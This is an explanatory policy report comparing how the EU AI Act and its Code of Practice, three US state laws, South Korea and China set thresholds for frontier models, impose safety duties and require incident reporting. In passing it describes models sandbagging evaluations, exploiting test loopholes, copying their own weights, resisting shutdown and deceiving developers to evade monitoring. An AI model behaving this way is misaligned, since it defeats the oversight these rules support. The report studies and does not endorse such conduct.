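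Better training methods make such mismatches more common. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After two years, a developer could match Model B's abilities, including its ability to help someone attack a computer network, with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American and South Korean thresholds. After five years, the developer would need 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the EU's presumption would not apply either.

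Cheaper chips cause a different problem by letting smaller companies pass a fixed threshold, even if their models are well behind the best. Raising the threshold would exempt these companies, but it would also exempt more of the efficient models that are dangerous. Lowering it would cover more of those models but also more of the smaller companies, so no single threshold can correct both errors.

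Distillation is a quicker way to get below the threshold. Suppose Model C has 1.5 trillion parameters and writes 200 billion tokens of worked answers. Its developer then trains a 20-billion-parameter model on those answers and 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Writing the answers takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token, and training the small model takes about 1.2 × 10^24. Even by the European Commission's method, which counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, the total is 1.8 × 10^24, less than a fifth of the EU threshold. None of the three state laws expressly adds the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's total. New York's 2025 bill had a separate provision for models distilled from a frontier model, but the final law does not.

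The thresholds also don't count the compute used to run a model. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Model A has 400 billion parameters, so each token it processes takes about 8 × 10^11 FLOP. A 500-token answer takes 4 × 10^14 FLOP, and one with a million tokens of reasoning takes 8 × 10^17, or 2,000 times as much. Model A's legal total is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in either case. Software that lets a model use tools or work with other models can also make it more capable without further training.

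However, the laws count compute used for reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay below 10^26 operations just by moving computation there from the initial training run. They leave out compute at the time of use, and often compute that a different company used earlier in the chain.

### Capability, size and users

A threshold based on capability would address the danger directly, as the US federal framework's classified hacking tests do. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have proposed a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Zhang and colleagues write that a model would cross a red line if it made harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread, and that developers would test for this with biology benchmarks. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology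 think tank ITIF, calls compute thresholds blunt and argues for oversight based on performance.

Capability tests are a poor way to decide whom a law covers, though. A developer can't run them until a model is at least partly built, and a weak result may mean that the testers did not find the right prompts or tools. If a law applies only to models with dangerous capabilities, every developer must also test its models to learn whether the law applies, including the small companies that legislators wanted to spare. Legislators still need a way to decide which developers must test, and compute is a reasonable one.

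Revenue is easy to audit and gives some indication of what a company can afford. That makes it a sensible test for California's upper tier, which legislators explicitly wanted to cover "well-resourced" developers. But it is a poor measure of danger, as Models B and C show. A spending test, like the one in New York's 2025 bill, comes closer to measuring the effort behind a model and covers laboratories funded by investment rather than revenue. However, its result depends on prices. If the rental price in the earlier example fell from $2 to $1 an hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million, and the developer would fall below the bill's $100 million threshold with the same model.

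The number of users is a better guide to harms that grow with an audience, such as manipulation or an unreliable service that millions depend on. South Korea uses it for a different purpose, to decide which foreign companies must appoint a local representative. Having more than a million average daily users there triggers the duty, as can high revenue. The number of users is a weak measure of the risk of catastrophic misuse, because one capable attacker may be enough. Regulators also learn it only after release, and nobody can reliably count the users of a model that people download and run on their own machines.

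### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms. They think the threshold only identifies models that deserve a closer look, and that regulators should use other evidence to decide how to treat each one. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise governments to be ready to replace the metric as well as update the threshold's value.

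This reply works only if a regime has a second stage. The American state laws don't have one for deciding which models they cover. They cover a mediocre model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP but would not cover the best model in the world if it was trained with 9 × 10^25. California's annual review produces recommendations, which the legislature would have to enact. New York's new AI office must include any recommended updates in its annual reports from 2028, and the Illinois agency must do so from 2029. South Korea has a second stage, but it can only remove systems from the tier.

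After the compute threshold, the EU has a second stage in which providers can rebut the classification of a model above the threshold and the European Commission can designate a model below it. Designation largely answers the objection about distillation, because the Commission can act on a model's abilities however little compute was used to train it. The Commission could also designate a model that becomes much more capable when users let it reason for longer.

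But designation is slower than a threshold. A provider below 10^25 does not have to notify the Commission, so officials or the Scientific Panel must first notice the model and gather evidence. Until the model is designated, the provider has no top-tier duties, and if it has published the model's parameters, anyone may already have a copy.

The legal standard is a further limit, because it rises as the most advanced models improve. A cheap model in 2028 that equalled the best models of 2026 might give an attacker as much help as they did, yet its provider could argue that it is two years behind and does not belong in the top tier. The Commission could answer that the model's wide use gives it an equivalent impact, but that argument would not work for a dangerous model with few users.

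## What must a developer do once its model is in the top tier?

In the EU, a developer with a model in the top tier must test it for severe risks, reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A developer that follows the Code also sends the AI Office a long report on each model by the time of release. The American state laws require less of large developers, which mostly have to publish their own safety rules and follow them.

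### Four duties in the Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* adds four duties to those that every GPAI provider has:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU, whether they come from developing the model, selling it or using it
- secure the model and its physical infrastructure against attack
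- report serious incidents to the AI Office

The article contains no numbers, names no tests and does not define an acceptable level of risk. The Code supplies much of the missing detail, and a provider can rely on it until formal European standards exist.

### The framework and the list of risks

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose drafting Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chaired, has three chapters. Only the chapter on safety and security is specific to the top tier, and it contains ten commitments. Our example is Model C from the previous section, which took 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and we assume that its developer has signed the Code.

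The developer starts with a safety framework that covers all its top-tier models. The framework sets out when the developer will test a model during development, how much risk it will accept, what safeguards it will add as models become more capable, and who is responsible. It also includes an estimate of when the developer will have a model more dangerous than any it has now. Managers must approve the framework within four weeks of the developer notifying the Commission about Model C, and at least two weeks before release. The developer then sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It reassesses the framework every year, or sooner if an event such as a serious incident casts doubt on it.

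Next, the developer identifies Model C's systemic risks. It must always include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others, such as major accidents or damage to democratic processes, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

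### Evaluation and the developer's own tiers

The Code requires testing methods that are at least state of the art, but it does not specify benchmarks. It suggests that testers usually need at least 20 business days. Testers must try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out the model's abilities, and must guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Because a refusal can hide an ability, they should, where appropriate, work with the version that has the fewest safeguards. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, though a rating such as "moderate" is enough.

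The developer must now decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it writes itself. For each compulsory risk, it defines what the Code calls "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of danger for its own models. These tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do. They are separate from the Act's legal tiers, which place Model C at the top because of its training compute.

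Suppose the developer sets three tiers for cyberattacks. A tier 1 model helps a beginner use existing hacking tools, a tier 2 model breaks into ordinary business software on its own, and a tier 3 model can take over a well-defended network. The developer tests for tier 2 with 50 programs and sets the threshold at 20 successful break-ins. Model C breaks into 16. The Code requires a safety margin to allow for problems such as testers missing part of a model's ability, so the developer adds a quarter to the score, which brings it to 20, and treats Model C as tier 2. A rival could set its threshold at 30 and put an identical model in tier 1. Both companies would have to justify their thresholds to the AI Office, but the Code does not set the number.

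The developer may keep developing, selling or using Model C only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as restricting or withholding the model. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

### Safeguards and security

For a tier 2 model, the developer might promise in its framework to filter out hacking requests and give early access only to vetted customers. The Code lists such measures as examples and leaves the choice to the developer. The chosen measures must withstand attempts to get around them, such as fine-tuning the model to stop refusing requests.

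The developer must also decide which attackers its security should stop. The list must include insiders, which under the Code include an AI model that copies its own parameters out of the company, and outside groups about as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The compulsory list does not name government hackers, but a developer must add any other attackers it expects. The detailed measures include a register of every stored copy of the parameters, encryption, and background checks on staff who can access them. A model is exempt from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

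### Outside evaluators and the model report

Independent evaluators must also test Model C before release. They cannot depend on the developer financially or take instructions from it about their conclusions. If outside testers with better tools broke in 24 times, the developer would learn that its safety margin was too small.

A developer can skip this step if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty. It can also skip the step if the new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". A model released before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference even if nobody assessed it under the Code, provided there are no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. This exemption does little to help developers at the frontier because, to qualify, the new model generally cannot score higher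 than the reference on the relevant benchmarks.

After release, the developer must give some independent researchers free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards, unless the model is no more dangerous than a safe reference model. The developer must not retaliate against researchers who follow the Code's conditions, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

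The results go into a Model Report for the AI Office. The developer must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It must also include all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, any available reports from outside evaluators, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months. The report is due by the day of release, though a developer acting in good faith can send a shorter version first and the rest within 15 business days. The Code has no approval step, so a developer can release a model before anyone at the AI Office has read the report. Developers must normally update the reports for their most capable models every six months.

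The public sees only summaries of the developer's framework and Model Report. The developer publishes these only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information.

The Code also only partly covers internal deployment. The developer must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, and the Model Report must describe how the developer uses the model to build or check other models. But the report is not due until the model goes on the market, so a developer could use a stronger model in-house for months before the AI Office received a report on it.

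### Who signed, and what signing changes

About 26 companies initially signed the code, according to Euronews (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small companies without a frontier model, so the safety chapter makes little difference to them.

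xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter and called the rest "overreach", according to TechInformed. It must therefore show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, claiming that it restricts innovation. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) notes that Meta refused even after the Commission had explained that companies could opt out of individual chapters. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories, and no well-known Chinese developer is on the Commission's list.

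Signing the Code mainly changes how the AI Office checks a company. The European Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the Code. A company that has not signed must report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about what it is doing. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and would have to sign again if the Code were revised.

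Signing the Code does not prove that a company follows it. In July 2026, shortly before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI published an account of how its safety work matches the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Such an account is useful, but it is the company's description of its own work.

### What the American states require

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the safety chapter might influence what is expected of frontier developers worldwide. California's law, signed two months later, also relies on a safety framework, but it lets the developer decide more of what the framework contains.

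In the text that AGORA reproduces, a large developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, cybersecurity, the use of outside assessors, and risks from internal deployment, such as a model getting around human oversight. The word "approaches" makes the duty weaker than it looks, because a framework that described only occasional use of outside assessors might well comply. California also has no general rule like the Code's that a developer must stop if the risks are unacceptable, so Model C's developer is bound by such a rule only if it puts one in its own framework. The developer must review its framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

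Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Model B's developer, which has $300 million in revenue, only has to give basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Model C's developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Both can put this information in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a model.

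California is stricter than the EU about models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, Model C's developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state may therefore learn about an unreleased model before the AI Office gets a Model Report, although a summary contains far less information. The summaries are exempt from public records requests.

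The law also protects whistleblowers who report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who came across a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. In the EU, a separate directive protects whistleblowers, and the Code mentions a non-retaliation policy only as one sign of a healthy risk culture.

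The New York and Illinois laws are close to California's, though DWT reports that Illinois has stronger rules on internal whistleblower channels. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes an Illinois transparency report with nearly the same contents as California's.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois goes further by requiring an outside check starting in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from relying on developers' own documents towards independent verification.

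Under the Illinois General Assembly's bill, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. It can see unredacted documents, although the developer may require it to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also get a redacted version, so the officials who enforce the law may know less than the auditor.

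The Illinois auditor checks the company, whereas the EU's external evaluator tests the model. Suppose a company promises in its framework to withhold any model that reaches 20 break-ins. The auditor can find out whether the company ran the test and kept its promise, but the bill does not require the auditor to judge whether 20 was a sensible threshold.

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also includes independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories. Meta thus accepted outside audits in principle in the US after refusing the EU's Code.

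### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of large-scale AI to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Developers do not need a permit to release a system.

China's security assessment, by contrast, takes place before release. The technical standard behind it includes quantitative thresholds, as Zhang and colleagues explain, so the authorities decide what counts as a pass. But the tests mostly concern content and security and are not designed to prevent catastrophes.

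Chinese developers deal with catastrophic risk mainly through voluntary promises. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised to assess models before releasing them and to keep testing them afterwards. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not publish the results.

| Duty | Who sees the document | Is the content prescribed? | Does an outsider check? | Is internal deployment covered? |
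|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU framework under the Code | AI Office in full; public summary where necessary | Topics yes, risk thresholds no | AI Office can assess it | Yes |
| EU Model Report under the Code | AI Office in full; public summary where necessary | Yes, in detail | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Partly; due only at market release |
| State safety framework | Public, with redactions | Topics only | Only in Illinois, from 2028 | Yes |
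| State transparency report | Public, with redactions | Yes, briefly | Only in Illinois, from 2028 | No; due at release |
| California and Illinois internal-use summary | State authorities | No | No routine check in California | Yes |
| Illinois audit report | Public and state authorities, with redactions | Yes | An independent auditor writes it | Yes, through the framework |
| China's security assessment | Authorities | Yes | Authorities, before release | No |

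### How good are the frameworks?

The EU and the three states all rely on documents that developers write themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025 by the risk-management group SaferAI, is the most detailed grading of these documents discussed here. It scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

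Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without defining them measurably. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" at crucial points, including decisions about pausing development. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

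Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so the 18 percent figure does not measure how safe the companies are. A company may do more or less than it promises. They mostly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involved judgment. The standard was demanding and came from an earlier proposal that one of them had helped to write. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The grades also predate California's framework duty and the AI Office's enforcement powers, so they do not show how developers have responded to either.

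Comparing the companies with each other is more informative, because it does not depend on what aviation or nuclear power can achieve. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. The difference was largest for governance, where such a company would have scored 75 percent and the median company scored 20 percent.

### Should developers set their own pass marks?

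Critics can fairly object that a company under commercial pressure chooses the test its own product has to pass. The developer in the earlier example could raise its threshold from 20 break-ins to 30 and avoid the stricter safeguards without making Model C any safer. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, and that several measured risk relative to their competitors. Companies that measure risk this way could all relax their standards together without breaking their own rules.

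The state laws may even encourage vagueness. A large developer in California can face a penalty for violating its own framework, so a precise promise is riskier than a vague one. Because developers must publish and explain changes to their frameworks, outsiders can more easily notice when a threshold is raised, but they can do little about a framework that never set one.

Defenders of the current approach reply that fixed standards would be premature. Nobody knows how many break-ins in a test correspond to an unacceptable risk, and a number written into law in 2026 could soon be useless. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A fixed pass mark would encourage developers to train for one test, which a model could pass while remaining dangerous. China's numerical thresholds do not refute this argument, because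 counting forbidden answers is much easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

The reply is persuasive about capability thresholds but not about governance. A company does not need new science to appoint a risk officer independent of the product team, set up an internal audit or state who can stop a release. Some companies already promise such measures, and the Code describes one arrangement of this kind that is presumed sufficient. State legislators could require these measures now and still leave the thresholds to developers.

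The objection is also weaker in the EU than in the American states. Model C's developer chooses its threshold in both places, but in the EU it must defend that choice to the AI Office, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that it has met its duties under Article 55. In California, a developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it has probably met the framework duty. In Illinois, auditors will be able to confirm that a developer followed its framework, but the bill does not require them to judge whether the thresholds were too lenient.

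## Which incidents must be reported in the EU, to whom and how fast?

The EU AI Act imposes two duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report to the AI Office "without undue delay", but sets no deadline in days. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, to report to national authorities within 15, 10 or 2 days, depending on the incident. People often confuse the two duties because both use the same definition of a serious incident and because the Code gives frontier developers deadlines much like those in Article 73. In December 2026, only the duty on model providers has practical effect.

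### Two duties, two recipients

Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires providers to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. This duty began on 2 August 2025, but providers may not yet have to report incidents involving models already on the market by then.

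According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report immediately once it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider (or in some cases the company using the system) becomes aware of the incident. This limit falls to 10 days for a death and to 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

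The provider must report the incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authority before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

Suppose the software company from the earlier example releases a redesigned applicant ranker in 2028 and finds that it is rejecting women in France, Germany and Spain. The company would probably have two days to report, because the same unlawful practice is harming people in three countries. If it happened in only one country, the limit would be 15 days.

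The Omnibus changed who receives incident reports for some products. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, a frontier developer that builds a hiring tool on its own model must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. The deadlines stay the same. Some providers have narrower duties because other EU laws already require similar reports. Medical device makers, for example, must report only infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73.

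### When Article 73 takes effect

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page still gives its start as 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the article will not apply to any system until December 2027 at the earliest, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not start before then, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) text.

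This is an inference, but the transitional rules make it hard for even a strict authority to argue that everybody already knows which uses are on the list. Those rules, which EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, exempt any system already on the market when the Act's high-risk rules begin, unless its design later changes significantly. If the software company starts selling its applicant ranker in November 2027 and never redesigns it, the company may therefore never have to report an incident, unless the ranker is intended for public authorities.

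### Which harms count

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it leads to at least one of four kinds of harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains this definition in the most detail. The guidance expressly excludes reports under Article 55, but the definition is the same for both duties, so it is still a useful indication for model providers.

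The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September, and took comments until 7 November. In May 2026 the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) page still offered only that draft, so the draft's examples are provisional.

The first kind of harm is death or serious harm to health, even if only one person is affected. In the draft, serious harm includes an illness or injury that puts someone in hospital, a temporary or permanent impairment of a bodily function, and a psychological illness that keeps someone from major everyday activities.

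A disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. The Commission would treat a disruption as serious if, for example, it threatened lives or destroyed key infrastructure, and as irreversible if physical equipment had to be rebuilt or essential records such as patient data were lost for good. An attack that blacked out a city for a week might not qualify if engineers restored everything, though it would count as harm to health if somebody died. A provider that cannot tell within two days whether the damage is permanent should file an initial report anyway.

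The third harm is an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. For this harm, the Act does not use the word "serious", so a single unlawful decision might be reportable if the text is read literally. The Commission proposes to count only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as a credit-scoring system that rejects everyone from certain neighbourhoods. It argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. That is sensible, but "large scale" is the Commission's addition and a court could reject it.

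The last category is serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no minimum financial loss. Under the draft, property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the loss should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. The effect on livelihoods also matters, so wrecking a farmer's only tractor could qualify. For environmental harm, the Commission considers how far the damage extends, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed.

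### What "directly or indirectly" means

The incident must lead to the harm "directly or indirectly". In the draft guidance, the Commission asks whether the harm would have occurred as it did without the incident. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on that reading to choose the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly harmed the patient, even though the doctor made the final decision. A probable link is enough, even without proof.

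The Commission would limit this to cases where people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It would exclude harm from unexpected use or unexpected mistakes by users.

These tests are harder to apply to frontier models, where the main worry is often deliberate misuse. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware that shuts down a hospital. The chatbot has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, and its provider might add that the criminal could have used another model. The lack of an ordinary malfunction is a weak argument against reporting, because the Commission does not want a strict line between incidents and malfunctions, and a provider that must assess its model for cyberattack risks can hardly call such an attack unforeseeable. The availability of other models is a stronger argument, although the phrase "in its concrete form" favours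 reporting because it points to the attack that took place.

### What the definition leaves out

The Act does not require providers to report near misses, because they do not count as serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. For example, an AI agent working for a customer might break into a water plant's control system, and an operator might disconnect it before it changes anything. Providers also do not have to report a model that deceives its testers or resists shutdown without causing any of the four harms. This limit matters for several real events of 2026. The OECD calls potentially harmful events "AI hazards", but the Act has no reporting duty for them.

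The Code partly fills this gap. A provider that reports a serious incident must eventually include related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. A provider must also update its Model Report if a near miss materially undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable. It must send the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it internally. But the provider judges whether a near miss has done this, and the Code allows a "reasonable" time to prepare the update.

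The Commission's worry about too many reports is a fair reason to exclude near misses involving high-risk systems, because thousands of companies may sell such systems. It is less convincing for top-tier models, because few companies develop them and the AI Office could presumably read a short notice about each near miss. Near misses also often provide the earliest warning of a problem, and the Commission itself describes incident reporting as an early warning system.

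### The Code's deadlines

The Code gives signatories a deadline for each type of harm. Three match those in Article 73, but the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches has no counterpart there.

| Harm | First report under the Code | Report under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | Not a listed harm |
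| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |

The five-day deadline also applies if the model itself copies its weights (its parameters) out of secure storage, even if nobody is hurt. The Code therefore covers one kind of dangerous behaviour that the Act's own list does not mention.

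A signatory's reporting deadline runs from when it becomes aware that its model was involved. If a provider reads about a poisoning on day 1 and learns on day 30 that the poisoner used its model, the time runs from day 30. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough to require a report. The Code requires providers to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, so they cannot just avoid finding out. They must also tell customers and other outsiders how to report incidents. The deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not explain.

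The first report must cover:

- when the incident began and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the evidence of its involvement
- what the provider has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

A provider must note in the report anything it does not yet know. Until the incident is resolved, it must send an update at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it must send a final report that adds a root cause analysis. The analysis covers the outputs that contributed to the harm, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The provider must keep its records for at least five years.

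### Providers that have not signed, and the 72-hour mistake

The Code's deadlines do not bind a provider that has refused to sign, such as Meta. xAI signed the safety chapter, so it has committed to the deadlines. A non-signatory must still report without undue delay, and the EU AI Act requires it to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The AI Office would probably use the Code as a starting point for judging a delay. A non-signatory might have little trouble justifying a 12-day delay in reporting a death, but would need a very good explanation for taking two months. A signatory that misses a deadline does not automatically break the law, because its legal duty is still the Article 55 duty to report without undue delay.

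Neither article sets a deadline in hours, although it is commonly claimed that the Act gives companies 72 hours to report. That number probably comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which generally gives organizations 72 hours to notify the authorities of a personal data breach. Both laws can apply to the same event, and agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide* rightly treats them as parallel duties. A company that leaks personal data may therefore have a 72-hour deadline, but under the GDPR and usually to a different authority.

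A company that uses a high-risk system may have to report an incident itself if it cannot reach the provider. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that a provider counts as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours. This period determines who must report, while the Article 73 deadlines for the report itself are still in days.

### The reporting templates

The Commission published a template for reporting incidents involving systemic-risk models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template's fields follow the Code's list of what a provider must report.

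The Commission states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, compares this to data breach notices under the GDPR, which do not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. Some doubt is reasonable, because the Commission's statement does not promise that the AI Office will ignore evidence of a violation in a report.

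act legal also found a practical flaw. The template has no field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, although the Code requires all three for a long-running incident. The Commission's separate draft template for high-risk systems does have such a field. It also asks for the date of the incident, the date of detection and the date when the company realized that it had to report, which would help an authority to check whether the report was on time.

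### A theft of weights, day by day

Suppose the developer of Model C, the large frontier model from the earlier examples, has signed the Code. Thieves copy the model's weights, and the developer discovers the theft six days later. In the table, the developer sends each report on the last permitted day.

| Day | What happens | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thieves copy the weights | Nothing yet, because the developer does not know |
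| 6 | Security staff discover the theft | The five-day period starts |
| 11 | The investigation continues | First report on the theft |
| 24 | The developer learns that criminals used the stolen model to attack a hospital, shutting down emergency care, permanently destroying patient records and killing a patient | Two-day and ten-day periods start |
| 26 | The hospital is still recovering | First report on the disruption |
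| 34 | The investigation continues | First report on the death |
| 39 | The theft is still unresolved | First update on the theft |
| 67 | The theft is still unresolved | Second update on the theft |
| 70 | The developer completes its corrective measures for the theft | The 60-day period starts |
| 130 | The developer finishes its analysis of the theft | Final report on the theft |

The first report, on day 11, may contain little more than the approximate date, the evidence of copying and the steps the developer has taken to secure its systems. The developer could report the disruption and the death together on day 26, and would then have to provide updates on the hospital attack every four weeks, starting on day 54. If the thieves also took users' conversations, the GDPR's 72-hour reporting period would run from day 6 to day 9.

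A developer that discovers the theft late can still file its first report on time, though the delay may suggest poor security, which Article 55 covers separately. The developer can also treat the theft as resolved on day 70 even if the thieves still have the weights, because the Code requires it to repair the harm only "if possible" and to assess and reduce the remaining risk. It can then stop sending regular updates to the AI Office, even if criminals are still using the model.

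Whether the Act itself requires a report on day 11 is less certain. Theft is not one of the four harms, and stolen weights on a hard drive are not yet a working AI system. The theft is also hard to classify as serious harm to property under the Commission's draft test, because the developer can still use the original. Recital 115 of the Act mentions model theft in the context of cybersecurity, separately from incident reporting. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation, so even a signatory could argue that it had nothing to report before the hospital attack.

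A signatory would have difficulty with that argument, because the Code sets a deadline for reporting the theft of weights, which would make little sense if theft alone never had to be reported. A company that has not signed has a much better case. It could discover the theft on day 6, say nothing until it learned of the hospital attack on day 24, and then claim that it had reported without undue delay. For those 18 days, the AI Office might not know that criminals had one of the most capable models in the world.

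## Which incidents must be reported elsewhere?

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", a much narrower category than the EU's serious incidents. In most cases, a developer must report an incident only after it has injured or killed someone. China's deadlines of a few hours apply to cybersecurity incidents in general rather than to dangerous behaviour by a model. South Korea's AI law has no procedure for reporting individual incidents, and the OECD and G7 schemes are voluntary.

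### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The three state laws define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition has four categories:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
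- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Besides meeting the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, a catastrophic risk must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The statutory text that Counsel Stack reproduces excludes risks from information already public in similar form, lawful federal activity, and harm caused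 by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

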